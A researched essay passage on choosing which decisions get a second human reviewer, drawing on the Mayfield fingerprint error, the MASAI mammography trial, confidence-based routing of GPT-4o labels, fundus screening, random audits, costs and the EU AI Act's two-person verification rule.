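The FBI made a mistake of this harder kind after the Madrid train bombings in March 2004. Spanish police had found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and an FBI computer search returned 20 candidates. One was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner declared a match, and two more agreed. The authorities arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks. An independent examiner appointed by the court also said the prints matched.

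All four were wrong. The Spanish police had told the FBI in April that their own comparison was negative, and in May they matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

The computer search had produced an unusually similar print, which made the first mistake more likely. Ulery and colleagues warn that searches of large databases can increase the risk of error in this way. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that, once the FBI examiners had noticed the resemblance, they began to read details from Mayfield's print into the crime-scene print. The later examiners knew that a colleague had declared a match, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than four independent opinions would have been.

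Blinded verification might not have prevented the mistake, because the resemblance could have misled an independent examiner too. But in the research by Ulery and colleagues and the research on the newer FBI database, no two examiners working separately made the same false match, even though the researchers had used computer searches to choose similar-looking prints. If those results apply to the Madrid print, four blinded examiners would have been very unlikely to agree on Mayfield.

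## Which decisions should get a second reviewer, and how should the review be arranged?

Four examiners looked at the fingerprint that the FBI wrongly matched to Brandon Mayfield. Few organisations could have four people check every decision, so most have to choose which ones a second person will review. If they choose poorly, the reviewer spends time on decisions that were already right, and serious mistakes go unchecked.

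### Every case or selected cases

Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 decisions, 1,000 in risky cases and 9,000 in routine ones. The decisions are wrong in 20% of the risky cases and 1% of the routine ones. Suppose also that a second reviewer with the final say corrects half of the errors but changes 1% of the correct decisions to wrong ones.

| Cases the second reviewer checks | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
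|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 290 |
| All 10,000 | 145 | 97 | 242 |
| The 1,000 risky ones | 100 | 8 | 198 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | About 15 | About 10 | About 285 |

Checking only the risky cases removes almost twice as many errors overall as checking everything, with a tenth of the work. By the break-even rule, this reviewer helps only where more than about 2% of decisions are wrong. The routine cases fall below that rate, so reviewing them adds errors.

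In the last row, the organisation cannot tell which cases are risky, so selective review achieves very little. Its value depends on how well the organisation can predict where the errors are.

### One radiologist or two in the MASAI trial

MASAI, the randomised Swedish trial, compared selective review with double reading for everyone. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of scans. Two radiologists also read the few scans that the software could not score.

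The table combines results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The interval cancer counts come from AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026). Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the clinics did not recall.

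| | Screening with AI (53,043 women) | Standard double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, counting readings at meetings to discuss difficult scans. The researchers didn't time the work, but at the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, the radiologists would have saved about 970 hours.

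The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it narrowly did so. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. Selective double reading with AI support was therefore not much worse than double reading for everyone, and may have been better.

The higher sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears, because it comes mainly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, and that number should have fallen much further if most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some may have been slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have found, or that would never have caused harm. The largest increase was in the lowest grade of invasive cancer, from 67 to 100. But screening with AI also found 16 fast-growing triple-negative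 cancers, compared with six under standard reading.

### Why MASAI does not isolate the second radiologist

Besides deciding how many people read each scan, the software marked suspicious areas on scans with risk scores of 8 to 10. Radiologists could see these marks after first looking at the scan without them. They knew every scan's risk score from the start, and their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Lång and colleagues hoped that knowing the score would make radiologists more alert on high-risk scans and less likely to recall women with low-risk ones.

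The trial therefore compares two whole systems. Removing the second radiologist from more than 90% of scans may have caused some cancers to be missed, while the AI's marks and scores helped radiologists find others. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 23 in a group of this size. If that figure applied here, the AI's help would have more than made up for those missed cancers, but the trial did not measure either effect separately.

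To measure what a second radiologist adds, researchers could give everyone the same AI help and randomly assign scans with the same risk score to one reader or two. According to Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, the MASAI team is now running the AI on the scans from the double-reading group. That will allow comparisons between scans with similar scores, but it won't show what a second reader adds when the first has AI help, because the radiologists in that group had none.

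### When a missed problem gets a low risk score

Lång and colleagues reported how many cancers radiologists found at each level of risk among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI risk score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The highest-risk scans seem to be the right ones for a second radiologist to read because they contained 85% of the cancers in the table, but the table includes only cancers that a radiologist found. If the AI gave a scan with cancer a low score and the only radiologist missed the cancer, the scan counts as normal until the woman develops symptoms.

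*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* covers ten Norwegian breast centres. The tenth of scans with the highest AI scores contained 93% of the cancers found by screening, but only 38% of the interval cancers, which two radiologists had not detected at screening. If a programme had used these scores to choose a tenth of scans for double reading, only one radiologist would have read the scans of most women with interval cancers.

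In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at the scans for 46 interval cancers. The AI had given 19 of them scores of 1 to 7, and the radiologists could see no sign of cancer in 12 of those. A second radiologist could not have found those 12, but might have caught some of the other seven, which showed at least a slight sign.

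The AI can also give a scan a higher score without finding the cancer. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined women who had previously had breast surgery or had markers left by a biopsy. Of 18 cancers missed at screening, the AI gave one an elevated score, nine an intermediate score and eight a low score. On the ten scans with intermediate or elevated scores, it marked the cancer in three and a different part of the breast in seven. In those seven, a second radiologist who concentrated on the marks might have correctly dismissed them and still missed the cancer.

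### Sending reviewers the uncertain cases

Another approach is to send reviewers the cases the AI is least confident about. This works only if the confidence score is lower when the AI is wrong, and technical choices that have little effect on accuracy can change the score.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested eight ways of setting up the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The setups matched labels already assigned by human coders between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time. A hypothetical rule then sent any answer scoring below 0.99 to a human reviewer.

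| Setup | Answers sent to a reviewer | Match with human labels, all answers | Match with human labels, unreviewed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Model reasons step by step before answering | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

Across the eight setups, the share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. With the default setup, reviewers would have seen about 240 of the 365 labels that differed from the human ones. With step-by-step reasoning, they would have seen only 11 answers in total, so at least 367 of the 378 differing labels would have gone unchecked.

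The comparison shows that an organisation could adopt a sensible-looking review rule, then lose nearly all of the human review by changing how the model presents its answers, without noticing any change in accuracy. It does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident, because the software took the score from one point in the model's output, and when the model reasoned first, that point may have come before its final answer. Yorke did not test whether reviewers would have corrected the labels they saw.

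*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that no rule for combining human and AI predictions is reliable in every situation without further knowledge of how those predictions are made, unless the rule effectively always follows the same predictor. One workable exception is to let the AI decide only cases that are truly obvious. A prediction close to 0% or 100% does not by itself make a case obvious, because the AI may be very confident and wrong.

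### Sending reviewers the disagreements

Another option is the tie-breaking arrangement described earlier, in which the AI and one person judge each case separately, and a second person sees it only if they disagree.

Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) simulated this arrangement in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, using 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI. Three specialists had labelled the photographs independently, so the researchers could try different pairs and settle disagreements with the remaining specialist's label. The ranges in the table cover these combinations.

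| Disease | Two specialists disagree | AI and specialist disagree | AI false alarms corrected | AI misses corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 5.7–10.3% | 6.8–11.2% | 230–338 of 358 | 2–20 of 67 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.9–1.7% | 1.8–2.3% | 65–70 of 72 | 17–20 of 37 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 0.2–0.3% | 7.3% | 490–492 of 492 | 0–1 of 2 |

Each photograph needed 1.02 to 1.11 human readings with the AI, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 when two specialists read everything. For diabetic retinopathy and vein occlusion, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. For macular degeneration, the share of cases found ranged from 84% to 95% with the AI, depending on which specialists took part, and was 85% without it.

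For vein occlusion, the AI and the first specialist disagreed on about 500 photographs, but nearly all of these were AI false alarms. The second specialist therefore mostly confirmed the first specialist's readings and caught few misses, despite the high disagreement rate.

The arrangement corrected far fewer of the AI's misses, particularly for macular degeneration. Both specialists had to flag a photograph to correct a miss. If the first specialist also missed the disease, that specialist agreed with the AI, so the second never saw the photograph. These figures may slightly overstate how well the specialists did, because the researchers treated a label as correct whenever all three specialists had agreed on it.

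Errors that both readers missed can make up most of those that remain after a second review. In the Strasbourg mammogram experiment, Sossavi and colleagues counted 45 cancers missed in the final decisions, and the first reader had also missed 32 of them. Bringing in a third reader only when the first two disagreed would not have caught any of those 32.

Asking the same AI several times is an even weaker test. On 908 questions, all eight of Yorke's setups gave matching answers, but 191 of those answers differed from the human label. These 191 make up about half of the default setup's differences from the human labels. Some of the labels may be wrong, but a reviewer who saw only the questions on which the setups disagreed would not see any of these 191 cases.

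### How random audits find confident mistakes

However an organisation selects cases for a second review, it learns little about the ones it does not select. It can learn about those through a blinded audit of a random sample of them.

When errors are common, a small audit is enough to find them. Under Yorke's default setup, about 16 of every 100 unreviewed labels differed from the human labels, and with step-by-step reasoning, about 31 did. An audit of 100 labels would have revealed either problem within a day or so.

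Detecting rare errors takes much larger audits. Radiologists in MASAI found one cancer for every 5,000 low-risk scans (scores of 1 to 7), so an audit of 1,000 such scans would probably find no missed cancers, even if the single readers had missed as many as they found. As a rule of thumb, if a sample of n cases contains no errors, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that radiologists missed fewer than one cancer per 5,000 low-risk scans would therefore take an audit of about 15,000 scans with no missed cancers.

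Another radiologist may overlook the same faint tumour. A better check for screening programmes is to re-examine the original scans when interval cancers are found later. Lång told Allegretto that the MASAI team is reviewing its interval cancers to see which were visible on those scans.

Audits have to continue after the system goes into use. In Yorke's experiment, 24.3% of questions received different labels from different setups, although overall accuracy barely changed. An update could therefore move errors from the cases that people check to the ones they don't. Yorke notes that British government guidance recommends testing the triggers that send a case to a person, but leaves organisations to choose many of the measures and thresholds.

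### What each removed error costs

The cost of removing an error is the extra cost of the second reviewer divided by the resulting reduction in errors. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016) gives these figures for 28,636 mammograms in Barcelona. Two radiologists read each scan separately, without AI. The single-reading figures assume that the first radiologist would have made the same decisions alone.

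| | One radiologist | Two radiologists | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | €1,135,445 | €1,318,968 | €183,523 |
| Cancers found | 137 | 148 | 11 |
| Women recalled | 1,322 | 1,366 | 44 |

Finding each extra cancer cost €16,684. About 72% of the extra cost was for staff, and most of the rest was for further tests. Six of the 11 extra cancers were still confined to the place where they began and might never have spread. Counting only the five invasive cancers raises the cost to about €36,700 each.

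These figures don't include the harm of false alarms. The second radiologist's 44 extra recalls included 33 women without cancer. If both kinds of error count equally, the review added more errors than it removed, so a cost per error removed is not meaningful. If a false alarm does a tenth as much harm as a miss, the 33 false alarms offset 3.3 of the 11 cancers found, leaving a net 7.7 errors removed at about €23,800 each.

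Posso and colleagues concluded that double reading did not appear to be cost-effective, partly because each extra cancer it found cost €16,684, twice the average cost of a cancer found by one radiologist. But an extra cancer nearly always costs more than the average, since the first radiologist has already found the easier ones. A programme needs to know whether finding that cancer earlier is worth €16,684, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the effect on women's health. Double reading also found few extra cancers, so the true cost of each could be much higher or lower.

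They also tested a simple form of selection, in which only women attending for the first time had a second reader. This found just one more cancer than single reading, at a cost of €53,312, even though these women had a higher cancer rate and no earlier scans for comparison. Extending double reading to returning women found ten more, at about €13,000 each. One cancer is too few to prove that first-time scans are a bad choice, but a high rate of problems does not guarantee that a second person will find many more of them.

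Using AI risk scores to choose which scans get a second reading could do much better. A second reading added about €4.60 in staff costs per scan in the Barcelona figures. The next table applies that cost to the MASAI scans and assumes that adding a second radiologist raises cancer detection by 13% at every risk level, which is the larger Dutch gain described earlier.

| AI risk score | Second readings per extra cancer | Staff cost per extra cancer |
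|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | About 38,000 | About €176,000 |
| 8–9 | About 1,600 | About €7,300 |
| 10 | About 120 | About €540 |

This is only a rough guide, as it combines results from three countries and leaves out the price of the AI and any further tests. The low-score figure would be too high if a reassuring score led the first radiologist to overlook cancers that a colleague who hadn't seen the score would catch. Even so, the differences are large enough that a programme with limited staff should probably start with the highest scores. On these figures, examinations scoring 8 or 9, which had one reader in MASAI, may also deserve a second.

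### The European rule that two people must confirm a match

By contrast, Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second reviewer for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it (European Commission, *Article 14*). Because the rule applies whatever the software's confidence level, it avoids the main weakness of selecting cases by score.

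Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt, but only where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match can do especially serious harm in these areas, as Mayfield's arrest showed.

The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments postponed it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for this group of systems.

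The rule requires both people to confirm a match, so they will confirm fewer false matches but also reject more true ones. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and correctly confirms 95% of true ones. Out of 1,000 false matches, one person would confirm 100, while two people working independently would both confirm only 10. Out of 1,000 true matches, the number confirmed would fall from 950 to about 900. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the pair would confirm 55 of the false matches, so adding the second person would prevent 45 false confirmations instead of 90.

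In the fingerprint research described earlier, no two examiners working separately made the same false match, which gives some reason for optimism. But those examiners were specialists, and a shop's security staff may have much less training. The software also picks the face in the database that most resembles the one on camera, so the same resemblance could fool both reviewers. The best test would show people the software's candidates, have them judge alone and in pairs, and count the false matches they accept and the true matches they reject.

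The law also leaves room for weak checks. In the Act's explanatory text, *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows the system's operator to be one of the two people and says that recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Neither the Act nor the recital explicitly requires hiding the first verdict from the second person. If the second person can see it, a log with two approvals would look the same whether they compared the faces or simply trusted their colleague, as with the second signature on a hospital's medicine chart.

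### Testing reviewers with planted cases

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers are checking by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. Cases the AI got wrong measure the correction rate, and cases it got right measure the harm rate. To test a second reviewer, the organisation can plant cases in which a first reviewer approved a wrong AI answer. Planted cases also reveal mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, and they let the organisation give reviewers individual feedback, which reduced loafing in the Berlin control-room experiments.

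The planted errors need to resemble real ones. If they are too obvious, as the clerical slips in the Miami-Dade fingerprint study may have been, reviewers will look better than they are. Mistakes found through audits, complaints or later diagnoses are a good source, although they leave out kinds of error nobody has discovered yet. Planting too many errors can also distort the results, because people search more carefully when they expect to find them. The organisation must remove every planted case before anyone acts on it.

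Small tests can be misleading, particularly about how often a second reviewer introduces errors. Suppose a random audit finds that 4% of decisions are wrong before the second review. In a test, the reviewer corrects 30 of 50 planted errors and changes one of 100 right answers to a wrong one. If those rates are accurate, the review would lower the error rate to about 2.6%, and at €5 per review, each error removed would cost about €350. But one changed answer in 100 is consistent with a true rate as high as 5%, which would raise the overall error rate to 6.4%. The organisation would therefore need to include several hundred right answers in the test before relying on the result.
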